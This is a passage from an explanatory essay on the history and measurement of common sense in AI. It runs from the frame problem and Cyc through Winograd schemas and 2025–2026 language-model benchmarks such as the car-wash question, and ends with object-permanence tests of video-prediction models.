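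### Reasoning from written facts

The plan to give a machine common sense in the form of sentences goes back to John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). The paper proposed a program called the advice taker, which would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. A progress report by McCarthy and Minsky, then colleagues at MIT, dates McCarthy's talk on the program to November 1958.

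His example was a man who is at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program has sentences stating where the man, the car and the airport are, and rules such as "if you are at home, you can walk to your car". It combines these until it proves that walking to the car and then driving will get him there. The design is attractive because anyone can teach the program something new by adding a sentence, without rewriting the program.

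Ten years later, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that such proofs also need a great many sentences about things that don't happen. In their example, one person telephones another. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, call the pair p and q, but suppose they are Ann and Bob. The program knows that Ann has a telephone, that Bob is at home and that Ann doesn't know his number. It has two rules:

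1. If you look up a number in the telephone book, you then know it.
2. If you have a telephone, know someone's number and dial it while they are at home, you will be in conversation with them.

From the first rule, the program can prove that Ann knows the number after looking it up. But it can't then use the second rule, because it can't prove that Ann still has a telephone. The sentence about her telephone describes the situation before she opened the book, and the rules allow for the possibility that looking up a number could make her lose her telephone. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a sentence saying that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number. The program needs a similar sentence about Bob still being at home.

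This is the frame problem. With n actions and m facts that might change, a programmer may have to write n × m such sentences. A simple household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 changeable facts would need up to 100,000, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

McCarthy and Hayes suggested listing only what each action changes and letting the program assume that everything else stays the same. This works well unless facts depend on one another. Moving a table doesn't normally move the lamp, but it does if the lamp is on the table.

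They also saw that the second rule is false as it stands. Someone may have torn out the page with Bob's number, or inked it over. The telephone company may have printed it wrongly, the line may be dead, or Bob may have collapsed. A programmer could add each of these to the rule as a condition, but the list would never end. Instead, McCarthy and Hayes proposed a rule that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation. The program then concludes that Ann will *probably* get through, unless it has information to the contrary, such as that the telephone system is out of order. They warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

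The ideas proved useful, though making them precise took about twenty years. In ordinary logic, new information never overturns a conclusion, so logicians had to develop "non-monotonic" systems, in which it can. McCarthy (1985) considered the frame problem "essentially solved" by this work, but this was slightly premature. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a simple case that defeated the leading methods. Someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots at a man. If as little as possible is assumed to change, two outcomes are equally good. Either the gun stays loaded and the man dies, or the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man lives. Researchers had largely repaired this fault by the early 1990s.

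McCarthy limited his claim to the narrow problem of representing what stays the same. He wanted a different name for the general problem that other people had in mind, which includes deciding what is worth thinking about. A program with ten million facts can't check every one before it picks up a telephone. Minsky observes that databases file things by how people describe them, but a person in difficulty often knows only what they want to achieve, not what to look for. He suspects that children link each new fact to the goals it might serve, but he doesn't explain how a program could do the same.

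### Cyc

The most determined attempt to write common sense down is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 and later moved to his own company, Cycorp. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, says the basic idea, which Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised, was to express knowledge as logical statements and combine them to derive conclusions.

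The statements, called assertions, are too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table (Lenat 1995). *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus 2023) explains that Cycorp's staff found them by taking ordinary sentences and asking what the writer had assumed the reader knew. In a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn while "its head" is wet, "its" refers to the horse, but if "its roof" is wet, "its" refers to the barn. To work that out, a machine needs to know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then made each fact as general as they could, so "horses have heads" became "animals have heads".

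One of the assertions in Lenat and Marcus's paper is "People love their children." In logic it is

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

which means that for any x and y, if x is a person and x is the parent of y, then x loves y. Cyc treats this as true by default, so an assertion about a particular cruel father can override it.

They show how the assertion might help a program answer whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program first assumes that the answer is no. It then reasons that a daughter is a child, so the person loves her; that a first step is a significant accomplishment; that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something; and that happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes, and the chain of reasoning serves as the explanation.

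The conclusion depends on every default holding. If each step held 99% of the time and failures were independent, a six-step argument would be right 94% of the time and a hundred-step argument only 37%. Cyc often produces arguments of about a hundred steps, and Lenat and Marcus accept that long chains can go wrong. Cyc also weighs arguments for and against an answer, which should catch some of the errors.

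Each assertion in Cyc belongs to one or more contexts, which Cycorp calls microtheories, so Cyc can hold assertions that would otherwise contradict each other. For example, standing up and cheering is a good way to show approval at a football match but not in a lecture, and who is king of Sweden depends on the year. When a new assertion conflicts with an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who can often resolve the conflict by putting the two in different contexts.

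Defaults and contexts handle exceptions fairly well in principle, but people still have to write the exceptions. In an article quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, the writer David Auerbach gives the example "Cats have four legs." Some cats have lost a leg, and a mutant might have five. He describes entering both rules and exceptions as a snowballing burden.

Cyc's inference engine, the part that draws conclusions, had to work out which of millions of assertions were relevant to a problem. A general theorem prover can in principle use any of them, but it is far too slow with so many to choose from. Cycorp therefore wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. The one for location stores in advance every place that contains another, directly or indirectly, so it can find in one step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another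 balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff asked human experts how they did it so quickly and often wrote a new reasoner based on the answer.

Lenat adds in a footnote that his team switched off the general prover around 2013, after noticing that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. Cyc's engineers had worked around the problem of relevance for the cases they had met, but a person had to find each new shortcut.

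### Size, cost and Kaku's several hundred million statements

Cyc had about a million assertions in 1995 and 5 million when Auerbach wrote about it, more than 25 years after the project began. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI*, published after Lenat's death in August 2023, puts the total at over 25 million. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* puts it at 30 million and says the work took $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

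Kaku wrote in The Independent that the need for several hundred million such statements had "effectively stopped progress" in AI for twenty years. Cyc accumulated 30 million assertions in forty years, an average of 750,000 a year, and at that rate 300 million would take 400 years. Cycorp added perhaps 2.5 million a year after 2013, but even at that pace the remaining 270 million would take more than a century. Cyc would reach 300 million in the early 2040s only if the total kept doubling every five or six years, as it did on average between 1995 and 2023.

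Kaku's number is less of an obstacle when expressed as a cost. Cyc's assertions cost about $7 each on average, so 300 million would cost about $2 billion. Anthropic spent nearly five times that on computing in a single quarter of 2026. But hiring more people wouldn't necessarily have helped. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams usually got less done in total because their work became less coherent.

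The number of statements is also a poor measure of knowledge. Cyc would need about 100 million separate facts, a third of Kaku's total, to know that no moose is a mouse and the same for every other pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Lenat's staff instead gave it the biologists' classification of species and a single rule that nothing belongs to two groups unless one contains the other.

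Auerbach reports that Lenat thought humanlike reasoning would require 100 million assertions. By Minsky's lower estimate, Cyc already has about enough. It still can't do what a child can, which suggests that Minsky's estimate was too low, that Cyc has the wrong facts, or that quantity was never the main difficulty. The history of the inference engine supports the last explanation.

Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a company called Lucid was selling the use of Cyc to banks and had worked with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for medical studies. Doctors typed a request in English, and the system was meant to explain why it had chosen each patient. These jobs are useful, but conventional databases with some expert rules can do much of the same work.

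### Two verdicts on Cyc

Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus published their defence of Cyc a month before Lenat died. They argue that it can do several things language models can't do reliably. It gives its full chain of reasoning, with the source of every fact. It distinguishes "every Swede has a king", where the king is the same for all, from "every Swede has a mother". It can represent what one government hopes another believes about a third. It can answer questions nobody has written about, such as how many thumbs Lincoln's great-grandmother had. They recommend combining the two kinds of system so each can check the other.

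Their examples of language models' mistakes come from 2023. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* bases its claims for Cyc on descriptions of how it works, and includes no systematic evaluation or scores on any public test. Marcus himself had complained in 2015, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

Liu's 2025 essay is an obituary for the project. In a passage quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Liu recalls that Lenat expected Cyc, once it had enough hand-written knowledge, to begin learning by reading and by running its own experiments. Lenat repeatedly said this breakthrough was close, but it never came. Liu also blames Cycorp's secrecy and insularity, and finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*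 (2025) is much more favorable to Lenat's aims, but also describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as "lukewarm", possibly because the system was closed.

Neither side is neutral, since Lenat spent nearly forty years on Cyc and Liu researches large neural networks, the approach that displaced it. But their verdicts are compatible. Lenat and Marcus are probably right that Cyc's answers are easier to check than a language model's, and Liu is right that Cyc failed at what Lenat built it to do. Some researchers want to try again. Chaudhri, Baru and 30 co-authors argue in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) that the goal of a broad store of knowledge like Cyc "still persists".

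### Learning by acting

Kaku calls the approach of Lenat and McCarthy "top-down", because programmers supply the knowledge. The rival "bottom-up" school held that a machine should learn it by acting in the world, as animals and babies do. Its best-known leader was Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who later declared Moore's law over. In his 1990 paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess", Brooks argued that AI researchers had been wrong to start with reasoning. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move about than to get from those animals to human reasoning, so he expected reasoning to be fairly easy once a machine could see and move about.

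Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors in a simple way. In one early robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot had no central store of facts and did not use logical proofs. Genghis, a six-legged robot about the size of a small dog, walked over rough ground without an overall plan for walking. In a 1990 experiment, it learned to coordinate its legs by trial and error, using switches on its belly to detect when it had fallen.

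This design avoids the frame problem in many everyday cases. A robot that needs to know whether the telephone is still on the table can look instead of proving that nothing has moved it. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. But a robot can't see tomorrow or the inside of Mary's piggy bank, and it is hard to see how layers of reflexes would ever lead to the idea of a birthday present. In 1993 Brooks began work on Cog, a humanoid robot meant to develop somewhat as an infant does. The project lasted about ten years, and Cog never came close to a child's understanding. His approach succeeded commercially in the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by a company he co-founded.

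Lenat thought a body was neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence. Minsky argued that experience alone isn't enough, since a kitten can't be taught to read or do calculus. Several groups had built "baby-machines" that learned from experience, and each made progress at first and then stopped. Minsky suspected that they failed because they never developed new ways to represent what they knew, whereas human babies are born with machinery for doing so.

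Kaku's own explanation of common sense favors the bottom-up school. He wrote in The Independent that people know water is wet "by experience", which computers lack. If he is right, several hundred million written statements may be a poor substitute for experience.

Minsky also considered letting a machine collect its knowledge from the Web or training a very large neural network, two methods that language models now combine. He doubted that the Web would be enough, because it leaves out what everyone knows, and he expected neural networks "to never develop much cleverness" because they represent knowledge as numbers.

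## Common sense learned from text

A language model can learn common-sense facts that its training text never states, because they help it predict the next word. Minsky expected the Web to leave out what everyone knows, and he was right that hardly anyone writes that mothers are older than their daughters. But obituaries, novels and family histories give the ages of many mothers and daughters, and the mother is always older, so a model can learn the fact from these examples.

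During training, a model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next in a passage. If it gave the actual next piece a probability of p, its error is −ln p, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce that error. Suppose the passage is "Anna is 34 and her mother is", followed by an age. A model that gives equal probability to every age from 1 to 100 has an error of ln 100, or 4.6. A model that gives equal probability only to the 30 ages that make the mother 16 to 45 years older than Anna has an error of ln 30, or 3.4, if the actual age is one of them. Over thousands of such passages, the adjustments raise the probability of ages that make the mother older than her daughter, although nobody has entered a rule about this.

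Text also contains traces of Kaku's example of the string. Writers describe people pulling toys, kites and light switches by a string, while "pushing on a string" is a figure of speech for wasted effort. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that in May 2021 Google claimed 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and 2 for "moving out of his new house". Anyone who counted these phrases could work out that people who buy a new house move out of the old one.

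Minsky's worry is still partly justified. A fact that never affects anyone's choice of words leaves no trace in text. Writing also overrepresents the unusual. For example, people mostly mention a sheep's colour when it is black. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, notes that whole communities often share everyday knowledge that nobody documents on the web.

### Winograd schemas

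In 2010 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with pronouns. He modeled the test on a sentence from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema.

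Changing one word defeats simple word association. If a program relies on "violence" appearing near "demonstrators" more often than near "councilmen", it will answer "the demonstrators" for both sentences and get one wrong. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, will also get one wrong. If an examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, a program using such a rule should score 50%, no better than guessing.

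The changed word must not give the answer away by itself. Levesque ruled out a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out a pair in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going fast or slow, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. These rules made schemas hard to write. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of them, at about three an hour, and the standard collection has fewer than 300 sentences.

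For several years the test looked very hard. At a 2016 competition that used 60 pronoun questions from books, the best program scored 58%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first score above chance on the standard collection was 57.1%, in 2018. Language models then raised scores quickly. Vid Kocijan, a graduate student, used one to reach 72.5% in May 2019, and another group had reached 90.1% by November. People score about 95%. Kocijan's result supported a 2011 remark by Ed Hovy, a language researcher, that a smart graduate student could probably solve the problem with the right resources.

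Kocijan later joined Davis, Gary Marcus and others in asking what had gone wrong with the test. Some of the schemas broke Levesque's rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. Working out what "it" means is easy because people speak of repairing roofs but not trees. Other researchers found 37 sentences of this kind among 273. That is too few to explain the high scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would score only 57%.

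A 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues offered three broader explanations for the high scores. The scoring was lenient, the questions still contained patterns, and the training text included the answers, because the schemas had been on the web for years. When Elazar's group corrected for these faults, the scores fell considerably. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense.

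### Tests built to resist shortcuts

WinoGrande, from 2019, tried to repair the Winograd test by making it much larger and filtering it. Online workers wrote roughly 44,000 problems, each starting from a randomly chosen how-to article to vary the topics. Other workers checked the sentences, and a program then discarded problems whose wording gave away the answer.

HellaSwag, also from 2019, is a test of choosing which of several endings best continues a paragraph. A language model generated the wrong endings, and a second program was trained to detect them. Each ending it detected was replaced with one it missed. People still found the right answer obvious, but the models of the time did badly.

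Such a filter removes only the shortcuts that its own program can detect, and a later model may use others. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) cites evidence that models did well by picking up subtle statistical features of a test's practice questions that were unrelated to their meaning. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that multiple-choice tests of reasoning suffer from leaked answers and inconsistent comparisons with people. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that by 2026 the best models were close to human scores on most of the older tests.

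Davis's list of common-sense tests had grown to 157 when he and his co-authors wrote about the Winograd challenge. They doubt that any set of many small questions of a single type can measure common sense. Developers usually draw the practice and test questions from the same batch, so a model can learn the habits of the people who wrote them. Coverage is also patchy. The Winograd schemas hardly touch on crafts or farming, and only one deals with what one person believes about another's beliefs. The questions are also nearly always multiple choice. Of 56 text tests on Davis's list, none lets a model answer questions in its own words.

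Kocijan and colleagues are harsher about WinoGrande, whose sentences often break Levesque's rules. They prefer larger tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or doing something new from spoken instructions. Those tasks are harder to mark, so researchers have kept writing multiple-choice tests.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

SimpleBench is one of the better recent tests because its questions are private, so few models can have seen the answers. It has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Each has six options, so guessing scores about 17%. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains that the published score is the average of five runs. The test's creator, Philip of the YouTube channel AI Explained, at first wrote that people could score over 90% while the leading models got less than half.

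The models have since almost caught up. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 76.4% in November 2025, according to SimpleBench. By June 2026 the leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable, with 81.9%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* puts the human score at 83.7%, which is below Philip's first figure and comes from only nine people. With so few people tested, the remaining gap of about four questions is too small to show that people are still ahead.

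*Global PIQA* shows how much a model's performance on common-sense questions depends on the language. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote questions about everyday life in 136 language varieties, each with two possible answers. About 60% of these questions concern things like local foods and customs. A separate set has 103 questions, each with four possible answers, and native speakers checked the translations. Some commercial models of early 2026 average over 90% on both sets, though the main results include no human score.

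In languages with little written text, the same models do much worse. The best result in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, is 33% on the translated questions, where guessing would score 25%. In Lingala, the best result is 92% on the translated questions but 72% on those written by Lingala speakers, even though the latter have only two options. This suggests that the models lack local knowledge more than they struggle with the language. The comparison is rough, because each language has only 100 local questions and some sets are harder than others, but it fits the idea that models lack everyday facts that few people have written down.

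### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four advised walking, even though he would need the car there to wash it (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*).

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* asked each model the question ten times. Five models answered "drive" every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 never did. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Wunderlich works for Opper, which sells access to AI models and advertises ways to make them more reliable, but he published the data from every run.

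He also had a survey company ask 10,000 people, and only 71.5% said "drive", although test writers commonly assume that everyone gets such questions right. Some people were probably tapping a button without reading carefully. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) similarly argues that an earlier study of simple statements overestimated people and underestimated models, and that people and the weaker models had trouble with the same questions.

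Later models still make mistakes of this kind. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests that can't work, each padded with numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. For example, someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, or to prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't produce a plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%. The previous versions of these models scored 44.5% and 41.2%.

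Wu and colleagues looked for weaknesses by rewriting the requests until a strong model failed and keeping the versions that worked best. They didn't measure how often people would run into these weaknesses, so the scores don't mean that the best models fail at half of everyday questions. More usefully, they found that models sometimes notice the problem and carry on anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did so in 44% of cases. When the researchers asked about the relevant fact in cases like these without the misleading task, the models often knew it. This is weaker evidence about the cases in which a model raised no objection.

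### Three readings, and what happens when the wording changes

One reading of this evidence is that machines have largely solved the common-sense problem in language, and that the questions they still get wrong are trick questions that also fool people. A less generous reading is that models imitate the answers people give without having a stable picture of the world. A third possibility is that the common-sense problem was always several problems, and models have solved some of them.

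Changing a question's wording is a good way to test whether a model has only learned a familiar answer, since such a model should fail when the facts change slightly. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* tests models with a short puzzle: Alice has some brothers and some sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Small natural variations in the puzzle exposed failures even in OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek R1, two models trained specifically to reason, though both are old by the standards of 2026.

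Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a better design and newer models in *The Model Says Walk*. They point out that a model may output "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because the model has learned that driving is the safe answer to questions about walking. To tell the difference, they also ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, when walking is fine.

They put together 100 such pairs, which typically differ by a word or two. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" means that the buyer no longer needs a vehicle to get it home. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on each answer and the change reversed it. They then measured

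S = P(cautious answer when the constraint applies) − P(cautious answer when it doesn't).

A model that always says "drive" gets full marks on the usual kind of test but has an S of 0. A perfect model has an S of 1. These are some of the results, from July 2026:

| | Cautious when the constraint applies | Cautious when it doesn't | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
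| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human score is slightly inflated, because the same people's ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. Even so, the best model matched it. Imitation of familiar answers does not easily explain this result, since changing one word reversed the right answer and the model usually changed its answer to match. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, never missed a real constraint, but in nearly a fifth of the cases without one it answered as if there were one, an error that an ordinary test would not have detected.

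All ten models Li and colleagues tested responded to constraints that didn't exist more often than they missed real ones. They most often missed constraints of the car-wash type, where something has to be physically present. On average, the models gave the correct, cautious answer 73% of the time on these, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

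Li and colleagues also tried to see how a model weighs the two considerations. They took seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance d they calculated

s(d) = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. If a model understood that the car has to come along, s would be negative at every distance. Instead s fell as the distance grew, in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, only lower by a roughly constant amount. The need for the car counted as one consideration among others, and a short enough distance outweighed it. Six of the seven models therefore advised walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

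This is the best evidence for the imitation reading, but it comes from fairly small models that had to answer at once. Most of the strongest models of 2026 work through a problem in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to take the car into account. But in Tang's set of 100 trick questions, extra reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three percentage points, and lowered them on some kinds of question.

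### Answers that models have seen before

High scores on old public tests are weak evidence of common sense, because the questions and answers are probably in the training text. The car-wash question now has the same problem. It spread so widely in February 2026 that the training text of any later model may include the answer and a long explanation, so a newer model may answer "drive" without having learned anything more about cars.

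But contamination can't explain everything. SimpleBench keeps its questions private, and scores on it have risen from about half the human level to close to the human level in under two years. Li and colleagues drafted new question pairs with help from Claude and finalised each batch before testing any model on it. Pairing the questions also makes memorisation less useful, because a model that had memorised the car-wash answer would tend to give "drive" even for the customer who only wants a gift card.

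Those results are evidence against the idea that models only repeat what they have read. They don't show that models would handle every everyday situation equally well, because people who write test questions tend to think of the same few kinds of situation. Global PIQA gives some idea of how models do on less familiar material, and their scores fall a lot in Lingala.

### Asking the same question twice

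Models often change their answer when asked the car wash question again, whereas a person who knows that the car has to be there will normally give the same answer each time. Eleven of Wunderlich's 53 models were right the first time, but only five were right ten times out of ten. Perplexity's Sonar, one of the eleven, first said "drive" because walking burns calories and growing food causes pollution. It then used the same argument to recommend walking in all ten later runs.

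Tang measured this across a wider range of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 with extra reasoning gave correct answers 80.3% of the time but answered only 74.0% of the questions correctly on every run. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the gap was 16 points. Tang describes ten runs per question but also reports 300 answers per model to 100 questions, or three runs each. The scores fit three runs better, so the gap over ten runs may well be larger. Another model marked the answers, and Tang had no formal human score for comparison.

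Such numbers are easy to overinterpret. A model that gives the right answer 95% of the time will get ten in a row only 60% of the time. The 71.5% in the public survey doesn't show how consistent people are, because each person answered only once. In the paired test, the strongest models gave the right answer at least six times out of seven in about 95% of cases. Their remaining errors were mostly consistent biases, such as too much caution, rather than random variation.

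The text around a question can affect a model's answer more than chance does. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 attempts when given a short instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result. With the same instruction inside either of two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it was right in 6 of 20 attempts with one and none of 20 with the other. A model whose knowledge of cars worked like a person's would not be affected this much by the surrounding text.

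Better instructions don't reliably fix the problem. Wu and colleagues found that simple prompts helped a great deal, but every request in their collection is a trap, so a prompt that made a model treat every request as a trap would also raise its score. Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three prompts on each of four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved S, and only by 0.04. When they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important thing in the question was missing, it identified constraints that weren't there 31 percentage points more often.

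### Which parts of the problem remain

The evidence fits the third reading best. Language models have acquired much of the huge body of facts that common sense requires, at least in languages with plenty of text. Nobody had to write Kaku's several hundred million statements, so the work of writing them is no longer an obstacle.

Language models have become better at handling exceptions and at picking out the facts that matter, but they remain unreliable at both. If a model answers that a lamp has to be carried by vehicle, it has applied a sensible rule where the rule doesn't hold. Other errors come from overlooking a relevant fact, as when a model advises a user to walk to the car wash, even though its training text usually includes thousands of mentions of cars being taken there. Some people who discussed the car wash question online in February 2026 recognised the old frame problem in it.

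The claim that the common-sense problem is solved in language is nearly true of the best models on short questions in English, but it is less convincing for long conversations or for languages like Ekpeye. The tests also cover only models available by mid-2026, and SimpleBench scores have improved so quickly that later models may not make the same errors. On Tang's questions, GPT-4o scored 39.7% and GPT-5.4, which is less than two years newer, scored 70.7%.

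## Physical understanding and the comparison with animals

Language models got their common sense from text, but a mouse's knowledge is physical and doesn't depend on text. A mouse knows that a crumb that rolls under a cupboard is still there, and that it can't escape through a gap narrower than its skull. Kaku's claim about animals depends on machines acquiring this kind of knowledge and acting on it.

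A machine could be "as smart as a mouse" in at least three ways. It could pass the tests psychologists give mice, learn as quickly as mice, or survive unaided where mice live.

Comparing a machine with an animal by test performance, learning speed or survival can lead to different conclusions. A program that masters a maze after a million practice runs passes the test but learns far more slowly than a mouse. In 2021 Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues at Caltech put thirsty mice in a branching maze with 64 end points, one of which had water. The mice learned the route after finding the water about ten times. A cockroach survives in most buildings but would do badly in that maze, and a laboratory mouse that does well in it might not survive a week outdoors. Survival also depends on teeth, fur and the ability to heal, which have little to do with intelligence.

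Kaku seems to have judged animal intelligence by something close to the ability to survive. In an interview with Der Spiegel in about 2012, he called mice very smart because "they can scurry around, hide behind things, look for food". But nearly all the evidence about machines comes from tests.

### Measuring surprise

Infants can't say whether a hidden ball still exists, so psychologists show them two similar events, one possible and one impossible, and time how long the infants look at each. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible one. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that infants keep track of hidden objects by three and a half months and, within the first half-year, notice when one solid object passes through another. Other researchers have found similar intuitive physics in primates, marine mammals, crows and chicks.

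In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used the same method on V-JEPA, a program from Meta that learns by watching videos, without being given any rules about objects. Its encoder network turns video into lists of numbers that describe it. During training, the program hides part of each video, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the numbers for the missing part. Predicting these descriptions instead of pixels lets the program ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

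A program like this has no gaze to time, but it does make errors. The researchers let it predict what comes next in a video and measure the distance E between its prediction and what happened. For a pair of videos that differ only in one impossible event, they calculate

S = E(impossible) − E(possible).

If S is positive, the impossible video surprised the program more and the answer counts as correct. Guessing would score 50%.

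V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes in which, for example, an object goes behind a screen and has vanished when the screen drops. It matched or beat the people who took the same test online. On two other video tests, GRASP and InfLevel, it scored only 66% and 62%. Smaller versions of the program were good at detecting that an object had disappeared or changed shape, but on GRASP they did no better than an untrained network at detecting impossible collisions or solid objects passing through each other. For each type of event, the researchers chose the video length that gave the best score, so these results are the best the program could do.

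About 1,300 hours of video was enough for V-JEPA to score highly on IntPhys, and 128 hours was enough to beat guessing. An infant awake for nine hours a day reaches 1,300 waking hours before the age of five months. If IntPhys measured what it is supposed to measure, V-JEPA would be learning about objects roughly as fast as a baby does, though it watches the same videos many times.

### A harder test

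*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic test with 1,416 videos. The scenes have shadows, cluttered backgrounds and sometimes a moving camera, and objects stay hidden for longer. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos have a brick obstacle in the way, so the ball should bounce off, and carrying straight on is impossible. The other two have no obstacle, so the ball should carry straight on, and bouncing is impossible. Each ending appears once where it is possible and once where it is impossible, so a program gains no advantage by rating every bounce as surprising.

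| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, unpublished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B (Nvidia) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

People found the new test easy, but no model did much better than guessing. The gap may look slightly wider than it is because the human figures are majority votes of three people, though the model scores in the first two columns are the best of several runs.

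The models may have failed because they lack memory rather than knowledge of physics. The prediction programs typically take in only 16 to 32 frames at a time, while a video lasts about ten seconds. Covering more time means skipping frames, which makes movement jerky and harder to predict. But poor memory still largely counts against the models in a comparison with animals, because knowing that a ball persists is of little use to an animal that forgets where it went.

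### How long a hidden ball lasts

A program can score high on IntPhys and still lose track of hidden objects almost at once. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a ball moving across a textured background and then hid the strip along which it was travelling. They had the program predict the contents of the strip and compared the prediction with two versions of the scene, one in which the ball was still moving behind the cover and one in which it had vanished.

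When the ball was first hidden, the prediction of one large version of V-JEPA 2 was closer to the scene with the ball than to the scene without it in 92% of cases. A quarter of a second later, that had fallen to 0%. The program did better with a ball that had stopped before it disappeared, but the same version still put it in the hidden strip only 41% of the time on average. Copying the last visible frame would have scored 97% or more. Hiding most of the rest of the picture too, as in the program's original training, let this version keep a moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, but didn't help two other versions.

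When a box closed over a ball, the encoder's description of the scene still contained enough information, throughout the three-and-a-half-second test, to work out that the ball was inside, but the predictor made almost no use of it.

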